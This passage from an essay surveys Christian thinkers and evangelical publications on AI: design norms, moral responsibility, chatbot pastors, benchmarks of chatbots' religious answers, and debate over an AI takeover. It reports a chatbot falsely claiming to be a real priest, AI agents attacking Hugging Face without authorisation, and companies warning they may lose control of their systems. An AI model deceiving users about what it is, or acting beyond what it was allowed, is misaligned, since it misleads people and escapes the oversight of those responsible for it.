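| Justice | Will poor churches get the software while rich ones keep their pastors? |
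| Caring | Does anyone actually care for the user? |
| Trust | Does it work as intended, and do people rely on it where they should rely on God? |

A better product could meet most of these norms, but on Schuurman's account none could meet the norm of caring, because AI "has no empathy, care, or awareness". He concludes that pastoral care is one of the callings that "should not be offloaded to a machine". He is happy for churches to use AI to arrange meetings and find hymns, and for pastors to use it to research a sermon, but not to decide the sermon's heart and focus.

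This argument shows that a chatbot is worse than a good pastor, but at three in the morning the alternative may be nobody. Postman's first question helps here because it draws attention to the pastor's absence, a problem that a telephone rota of church members might solve better than a chatbot. But a rota takes time to organise, so it would not help someone who needs to talk that night.

Schuurman also objects to the persona, arguing in the 2023 article that honesty should keep people from creating machines that pretend to be human and that building one may amount to deception. Yet Gordon College's *Can AI Chatbots Reflect the Image of God?* (2024) reports that he built a chatbot to speak like C. S. Lewis. Presumably no one who tries it thinks that Lewis, who died in 1963, is replying. By the same reasoning, a chatbot pastor clearly labeled as software deceives no one, so the objection to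 it has to rest on the absence of care.

### Who answers for the machine

Schuurman argues in the 2023 article that AI cannot be virtuous because it cannot be morally responsible. Following Aristotle, he holds that a responsible agent must have a choice about what it does and be aware of what it is doing. He says AI fails the first condition because a neural network's inputs determine its outputs once training has fixed its numerical weights, and fails the second because it has no more awareness than a spreadsheet.

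His argument about choice is odd for a Calvinist. The Reformed confessions teach that God ordains whatever happens and that people are still responsible for their sins. If so, an agent can be responsible for an action even if something else determined it. The case against machine virtue therefore depends on awareness.

Schuurman allows for what he calls "virtue-by-proxy", in which programmers train a system to behave as a virtuous person would. A self-driving car might copy a courteous driver. He admits that the idea has "extremely limited" practical use, partly because programmers can't reduce virtue to numbers. He quotes a document in which computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers hold that the people who design, develop or deploy a system are responsible for its foreseeable effects.

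He applies similar reasoning to weapons. In the 2019 article, he only asked whether armies should be allowed to use lethal autonomous robots. *Beyond Babel*, his August 2026 interview with Camden Bucey for Reformed Forum, discusses the need to keep human moral judgment and accountability "in the loop". That goes beyond the American statement of 2019, because a weapon that picks its own targets leaves no person to judge each attack. The two men also contrast Christian hope with the Babel-like ambition of building a heaven on earth, and they want Christians to build for the good of their neighbours while they wait for the new Jerusalem.

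### When the makers may lose control

In the 2018 paper, Schuurman mentioned Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI and described films in which machines turn on their creators. He then wrote that "while these threats may seem far-fetched", job losses were the more immediate concern. He cited one prediction that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk and another that only 9 per cent were at high risk. The sentence about far-fetched threats also appears in the 2019 version.

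He had reasons to distrust that impression. Right after describing it, he recalls that as a graduate student he thought self-driving cars were unlikely to be feasible, and that engineers demonstrated them within about a decade. He ends the paper with Amara's law, that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Some of the people building the most capable AI systems now say they may lose control of them.

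Schuurman has since come closer to the problem but has not dwelt on it. The 2023 article has a paragraph on value alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people actually want. It cites Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines we cannot interrupt and Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the earth into paper clips. In an April 2025 talk, *Spring Convocation (2025) at Montreat College*, he described AI as neither saviour nor demon and suggested that its future may lie in assistants working alongside people. Calvin University's *Christian Wisdom for the Age of AI* lists his talks through May 2026, and the recent titles concern common grace and the biblical story rather than agents or superintelligence.

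Schuurman's most direct comment on a machine out of control is in his 2025 Christianity Today essay *AI Won't Get Us to Heaven*. The essay mainly argues that computers may have a place in the new creation, along with harps and the ships of Tarshish in Isaiah 60. God's plans do not depend on clever AI, he writes, "nor can a powerful rogue machine derail his plans". This assurance, like the American signers' confidence in providence, leaves open how many people such a machine might harm first.

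His norms apply even when nobody means any harm, since *Shaping a Digital World* compares software bugs with the thorns and thistles that follow the fall in Genesis 3. The transparency norm requires that users can recognise dangers and diagnose failures, and under the trust norm a product should work as its makers intended. A company that says it may lose control of its product has admitted that the product might not meet the trust norm. Loss of control is then also a foreseeable effect, for which the company's own people would be responsible. Schuurman could therefore conclude that they should not release such a system, and perhaps should not build it. He would then have to qualify his remark to the Calvin Institute of Christian Worship that asking whether AI is good or bad is "the wrong question", because it might be the right one for this kind of AI.

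However, the norms have a practical weakness. Designers normally learn from failures and correct them, but a system that escaped control might not leave them the chance.

### Ellul's objection and the Reformed reply

The French Protestant thinker Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) offers a bleak explanation of why people might build a machine they fear. His main subject was "technique", by which he meant all the methods, including machines, that people devise in pursuit of "absolute efficiency in every field of human activity". Christianity Today's *Jacques Ellul* (1984) compared him to Samson, trying to pull down the pillars of a technological society. *Technological Pessimism* (1994) groups him with thinkers who believe that technology destroys freedom, corrupts society and degrades nature. On a view like his, a laboratory that slows down for safety loses to a faster one, so its engineers' good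 intentions make little difference.

Egbert Schuurman learned from Ellul but thought Ellul left people too little to do, objecting that Ellul and his followers make the problems of technology too heavy for people to bear (Schuurman, 1979). According to Bishop, Schuurman rejects both pessimism and determinism, traces modern technology to the religious beliefs behind it, and calls for an ethics of responsibility. This gives people a way to act, because they can change what they believe.

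Derek Schuurman and Ellul also read Genesis 4 differently. Ellul noticed that the first people to develop technology belonged to the family of Cain, the first murderer. Schuurman takes two members of that family, Jubal with his harp and Tubal-Cain with his metal tools, as examples of people discovering what God had put into creation. His reading relies on the doctrine of common grace, under which God can give good gifts through Cain's descendants.

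Still, he concedes much to Ellul. He writes that AI, "left on its own", will probably put efficiency ahead of people, and that automation tends to concentrate power in fewer hands. If that is right, virtuous programmers are not enough, because a company can replace one who refuses to build something dangerous.

Kuyper offers a better answer than the design norms do. He condemned factory owners who treated workers as "machines of flesh", called this a breach of the commandment against killing, and wanted the government to step in when one part of society tramples on another. Schuurman applies this argument to workers who lose their jobs to automation. It would apply at least as well to a company whose product endangers everyone. Schuurman supported regulation when he spoke at Gordon College in November 2024, but he wanted it to create guardrails that protect people and their information, a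 much smaller aim than stopping a company from building what it cannot control.

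## Christianity Today, The Gospel Coalition and Evangelicals Now

Lennox and Schuurman have reached readers through the evangelical press, which also publishes writers who disagree with them. Christianity Today, which interviewed Lennox in 2020, is an American magazine that the evangelist Billy Graham founded in 1956 for evangelicals of many denominations. The Gospel Coalition, which reviewed *2084*, is a network of mostly Reformed pastors and churches with a large website for church leaders and members. Evangelicals Now is a British monthly newspaper for conservative evangelicals.

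### What chatbots do to the people who use them

Kate Lucky interviewed Christians who work in technology or study it, many of them in Silicon Valley, for Christianity Today's 2023 cover story *AI Will Shape Your Soul*. They worried more about how talking to a chatbot affects the user than about what a chatbot is. Paul Taylor, a pastor in Palo Alto who used to work at Oracle, said he was getting into the habit of a certain kind of conversation "even if there's nobody on the other end of the line". People who bark orders at software may start treating other people the same way, or lose patience with a relative who takes offence because they are used to a companion that never does.

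Lucky's interviewees disagreed about how attractive the bots would be. Richard Zhang, a researcher at Google DeepMind, saw little risk of addiction because the bots generally had no personality. Lexie Wu, a product manager at Quora, thought they were already too chummy. Wu was closer to the truth, as The Gospel Coalition's *Can You Rely on AI for Theology?* cites a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI as a companion. That figure shows how popular companions are, but not how they affect character, and Lucky quotes no study of whether people who are rude to chatbots become ruder at home.

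Taylor was reassuring about machines escaping control because he did not believe that a sovereign God would let people "transcend our limitations" and become Frankensteins by accident. Like the 2019 signers' trust in providence, this belief rules out little, because a machine could be very dangerous without anyone transcending human limitations. In the same issue, Christianity Today's columnist Bonnie Kristian called most machines "morally neutral tools", which Schuurman denies and which is hard to reconcile with the cover story.

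In May 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a chatbot that could laugh, sing and tutor a child in geometry. Moore (2024), then editor in chief of *Christianity Today*, warned in *A New Era of AI Is Here* that the church was not ready. He also discussed Father Justin, a chatbot that the group Catholic Answers had built to explain doctrine. It claimed to be a real priest and approved of baptising a baby with Gatorade in an emergency, so the group began presenting it as a lay theologian instead.

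Moore did not tell churches to avoid AI. An AI expert had told him that people admit things to a machine that they would hide from a person, which reminded him of Nicodemus, who brought his questions to Jesus at night. But even an anonymous tract has a human being behind it, and Moore believes that in the gospel people hear Christ himself rather than information. He was "almost persuaded" that AI is a tool like the quill Paul wrote with. He held back mainly because of a feeling of unease, which he thought might contain some wisdom but never quite turned into an argument.

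### The 2025 issue on being human

Christianity Today's *July/August 2025* issue (2025) carried about a dozen pieces on AI and what sets people apart from it. The theologian Miroslav Volf asked whether being merely human is something to overcome, and Kelly Kapic argued that God works more slowly than an efficient machine. Moore wrote on the image of God. He recalls in *Moore to the Point 9-3-25* (2025) that he included AI in an ethics exam at Southern Seminary nearly twenty years earlier.

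The most practical article is *In Those Days, There Was No King Over AI*, written for Christianity Today by Stephen Carradini, who teaches technical communication at Arizona State University. He compares the AI industry to Israel in the Book of Judges, where everyone did what was right in their own eyes. He rejects both hype and fear, and he denies that AI is inevitable.

Carradini's laboratory had built a chatbot to explain Arizona's complicated water supply. The chatbot also used water, because data centres need cooling. It had used about 35 gallons so far, while one huge data centre in the state can use 1.25 million gallons a day. He judged the information worth the water.

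He had more trouble with companies taking writing without permission to train their models. If asking or paying every writer is impossible, he says, the right thing would be to stop using AI in its current form. Yet he keeps the bot running and promises to close it if current practices turn out to be illegal, which is a lower standard than the one he has just set. Comparing the present to Judges, he complains that nobody governs AI, but his advice is for individuals deciding how to love their neighbours. He doesn't discuss whether AI needs a powerful regulator. Israel did eventually get a king, after Samuel had warned that he would take their sons and their fields, so the Bible offers material for both sides.

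Some of the readers' letters in Christianity Today's *‘Can We Just Ignore It? Nope.’* were sharper than the articles. Stephanie Wilsey was surprised that none of the four experts in a discussion of intelligence studied human intelligence. Johan Serré proposed defining intelligence as the ability to make righteous choices before God. By that definition AI is plainly not intelligent, but we would need another word for the abilities that make it useful or dangerous. Andrew Cornell pointed out that a convincing fake person could fool us whether or not it was a genuine being.

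### "We do not write with AI"

In April 2026, after a report that a New York Times article had been produced largely with AI, Christianity Today (2026) published its rules for writers. They may use AI as a search engine if they check every source themselves, and to transcribe interviews if they read and check the transcript and choose the quotations by hand. They may not use it to pitch, outline, argue or phrase an article. Grammarly and Microsoft's Copilot are also forbidden, but traditional spell-check is allowed. The magazine can cancel the commission of anyone it believes has broken the rules. It admits that AI detectors make mistakes and promises to assume the best of its writers.

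The stated reason is that human editors are there to help with outlines and sentences. The magazine's earlier coverage offers a stronger reason, which is that what people do repeatedly forms them. TaxProf Blog's *AI, Your Brain, and Faith* (2026) quotes an August column in which Moore discusses David Brooks's fear of a "cognitive underclass", people who let AI make reading and writing easier until they can no longer do either well.

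The policy is stricter than the 2023 cover story. Lucky had praised Kenneth Arnold, a colleague of Schuurman's at Calvin, for building an AI writing coach that puts questions and suggestions in the margin so that people write more slowly and think harder. Under the policy, Christianity Today's writers could not use this coach. Searching is also hard to separate from planning, since a writer who asks AI to find the main arguments about a subject has probably received much of an outline.

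### Paul Kingsnorth's "Against the Machine"

Paul Kingsnorth would go much further. He is an English writer living in Ireland, a former environmental activist and Wiccan who converted to Eastern Orthodox Christianity. In his view, "the Machine" began as a preference for the mechanical over the natural and the central over the local, and is now embodied in digital technology. He sees parallels between its spirit and that of the Antichrist. This language is apocalyptic, but it does not depend on Lennox's futurist reading of Revelation, because Kingsnorth thinks the Machine has been at work since the Industrial Revolution.

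Justin Ariel Bailey, a theologian at Dordt University in Iowa, reviewed Kingsnorth's book for Christianity Today in *One Machine to Rule Them All*. He begins from the usual Reformed position that invention is good but people make idols of it. But he admits that Kingsnorth has left him "haunted" by large computer systems that treat people like things. His university uses one from Oracle, and his wife struggles with another in health care. He connects these systems with an 1869 lecture in which Kuyper attacked uniformity as the curse of modern life.

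Bailey doesn't share Kingsnorth's despair. Kingsnorth thinks the West is already dead and that only small communities can be rebuilt, whereas Bailey points to the Resurrection and calls the Machine "only an interlude". Bailey also asks how far Christians should opt out of digital life, and how far they can, but doesn't answer. Kingsnorth's own evidence is discouraging, since he found monks using iPhones on Mount Athos.

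Kingsnorth blames the Machine for slavery, colonialism, environmental damage and screen addiction. The idea is so broad that it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence against it. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer was less sympathetic than Bailey and objected that Kingsnorth's remedy is a mysticism with "pagan overtones".

### The AI Christian Benchmark

The expert who spoke to Moore in 2024 had warned that people would certainly ask chatbots about God and might hear only wrong answers. Michael Graham, of The Gospel Coalition's Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics, tried to find out what they would hear. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, published in September 2025, used seven questions that people often type into Google: who Jesus is, whether he really lived, whether he rose from the dead, what the gospel means, whether God exists, why God permits suffering and whether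 people can trust the Bible.

Graham's team put them to the free versions of seven popular AI systems, without saying who was asking or why. Seven scholars marked the answers by hand, among them Peter Williams of Tyndale House in Cambridge and Michael Kruger of Reformed Theological Seminary. A mark of 65 out of 100 meant that an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. A mark of 80 meant that it also reflected historic Protestant confessions and The Gospel Coalition's own founding documents. Graham gives these overall scores:

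| System | Score | How the report describes its answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 | Lead readers towards Christian faith |
| Perplexity | 64 | Lead readers towards Christian faith |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | Present all sides |
| GPT-4o | 59 | Present all sides |
| Grok 4 | 52 | Lead readers away from Christian faith |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 | Lead readers away from Christian faith |
| Llama 3.7 | 40 | Lead readers away from Christian faith |

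Llama's answers were about a third as long as the others, and it mostly did not answer whether God exists. Its answer on the resurrection was that there is "limited empirical evidence" either way, while DeepSeek's was that many scholars consider the resurrection highly probable.

Graham told The Gospel Coalition that DeepSeek was "by far" the best, but it tied with Perplexity and scored three points higher than Gemini. None of the seven systems reached 65 overall, so even the best fell just short of the scholars' standard for the Nicene Creed.

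The report attributes the differences to alignment, the stage at which a company trains a model to be helpful and to avoid harm. It argues that "there is no other theory" that explains such different answers from systems with similar technology and data. It suggests that DeepSeek did well because people interfered less with its religious answers.

There are other possible explanations. The report's notes identify the winner as DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is a different system from the full R1. DeepSeek made this small model by training one of Alibaba's models on the output of the much larger R1. Perplexity searches the web before it answers. A model that answers the same question repeatedly will often start with the same likely words, though the report treats near-identical opening sentences as a sign of human interference. The report's glossary also records substantial human involvement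 at DeepSeek, where staff curated 1.5 million examples to make an earlier model helpful and safe.

The report acknowledges that seven questions is a small test. It also judges the answers by a confessional standard. A church may reasonably want to know how well chatbots teach its creed, but a Muslim, a historian or a child doing homework could also ask "Who is Jesus?", and for them an answer that sets out several views may be the most useful. Graham's team asks companies to be more "hands-off" and also to answer from within the tradition the question seems to come from. But the second request would require training the model, which is also a form of alignment.

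The companies have replaced these models, and the report noted that early results from Llama 4 were much better. A more lasting finding may be that every system can earn full marks if the user asks for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. The test therefore measured the models' default answers rather than their knowledge. The Gospel Coalition does not recommend DeepSeek, whatever its results, because of worries about privacy and the Chinese Communist Party.

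### Gloo's larger test

Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, tested twenty models on 807 questions about faith, character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health and money. They work for Gloo, which sells AI to churches and so gains if general-purpose models look unsuitable. One of them, Steele Billings, is president of Gloo AI, according to Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*

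AI judges scored each model on two scales, one for human flourishing in general and one for a Christian account of it. Every model scored lower on the Christian scale, where the average was 61, compared with 78 on the general scale. The gap was 31 points for faith and 5 for health. Alibaba's Qwen3 came first with 70, and a small Llama model came last with 41.

One question came from a person struggling to forgive a friend. A typical answer recommended forgiveness for the user's own healing, along with keeping a journal and perhaps seeing a therapist. It lost marks on the Christian scale because it mentioned neither Scripture nor reconciliation, although the user had not claimed to be a Christian. Models will score lower when they are marked on a requirement they were not told about, so the 17 points reflect the marking as much as the models. The averaging method also gives weak areas extra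 weight, so that scores of 90 and 40 combine to give 60 rather than the simple average of 65.

Even so, Skytland and colleagues are right that the typical answer is not neutral. Many Christians would reject the view that forgiveness is mainly for the benefit of the person who forgives. Skytland and colleagues call the effect of many such answers "digital catechesis", religious instruction that nobody intended. Like Lucky, they give reasons to expect this effect but have not measured it in users.

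Their results also weaken The Gospel Coalition's explanation. The small Llama model came last on the general scale too, which suggests that ability matters as well as alignment. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which Graham's scholars placed near the bottom, scored slightly above average on Gloo's Christian scale.

A writer for The Gospel Coalition uses the phrase "humanity of the gaps" for the habit of defining people by what machines cannot yet do. For example, Christians say that AI will never be creative, and then it begins to produce paintings.

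### Christian scientists on an AI takeover

Milla Ling-Davies asked Christian scientists and thinkers about recent AI news for *AI takeover*, published in Evangelicals Now on 15 September 2026. In July, a swarm of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, without authorisation. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than ten per cent, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down.

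Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was "a little cynical" about companies that start urging caution just as their share prices look shaky, though he agreed that AI puts much at risk. His suspicion is reasonable, but a self-interested warning can still be correct. Merrifield himself noted that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for years, and share prices don't explain their warnings. Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, was more willing to believe the companies that month. The heads of the most influential companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and Moore asked why no one cares.

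John Wyatt, of the AI Christian Partnership, thought the risk of extinction was "overblown" but expected that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially if evil people used them. The Hugging Face attack suggests he should worry at least as much about agents that attack without being told to.

David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, was the most dismissive. He called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview", meaning the view that the mind is only matter. Schuurman and Carradini say much the same about inevitability. But superintelligence could be avoidable and still be coming, and materialism is relevant only if a superintelligence would need a mind like ours. AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and nobody had to settle first whether those systems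 have souls. None of this proves that superintelligence will arrive. But if machines lack some immaterial ingredient, Watts needs to explain why planning a disaster would require it, when the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without it.

Watts also argued that superintelligence could replace humanity only through robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia. He is probably right that machines would need bodies, or willing human helpers, to keep power stations running after the rest of us had gone. But they could do enormous harm without robots. Amodei's essay discusses biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most people now depend on electricity for clean water and food. Watts also predicted that superintelligent robots, having learned human selfishness from the internet, would split into factions and threaten one another with destruction, but such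 a conflict could endanger people too.

David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University, used the story of the Tower of Babel to argue that people have always used technology to seek fame, fortune and security apart from God. He said that companies selling utopia and politicians fearing Armageddon both add to the hype, and he advised caution. His view is compatible with putting the risk of extinction at almost nothing or at one in ten.

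All of them agreed that Christians should not simply reject AI. Two American evangelical leaders had already taken this view, but with much greater alarm. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that in 2025 Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore asked the president for rapid work on AI that cures diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".
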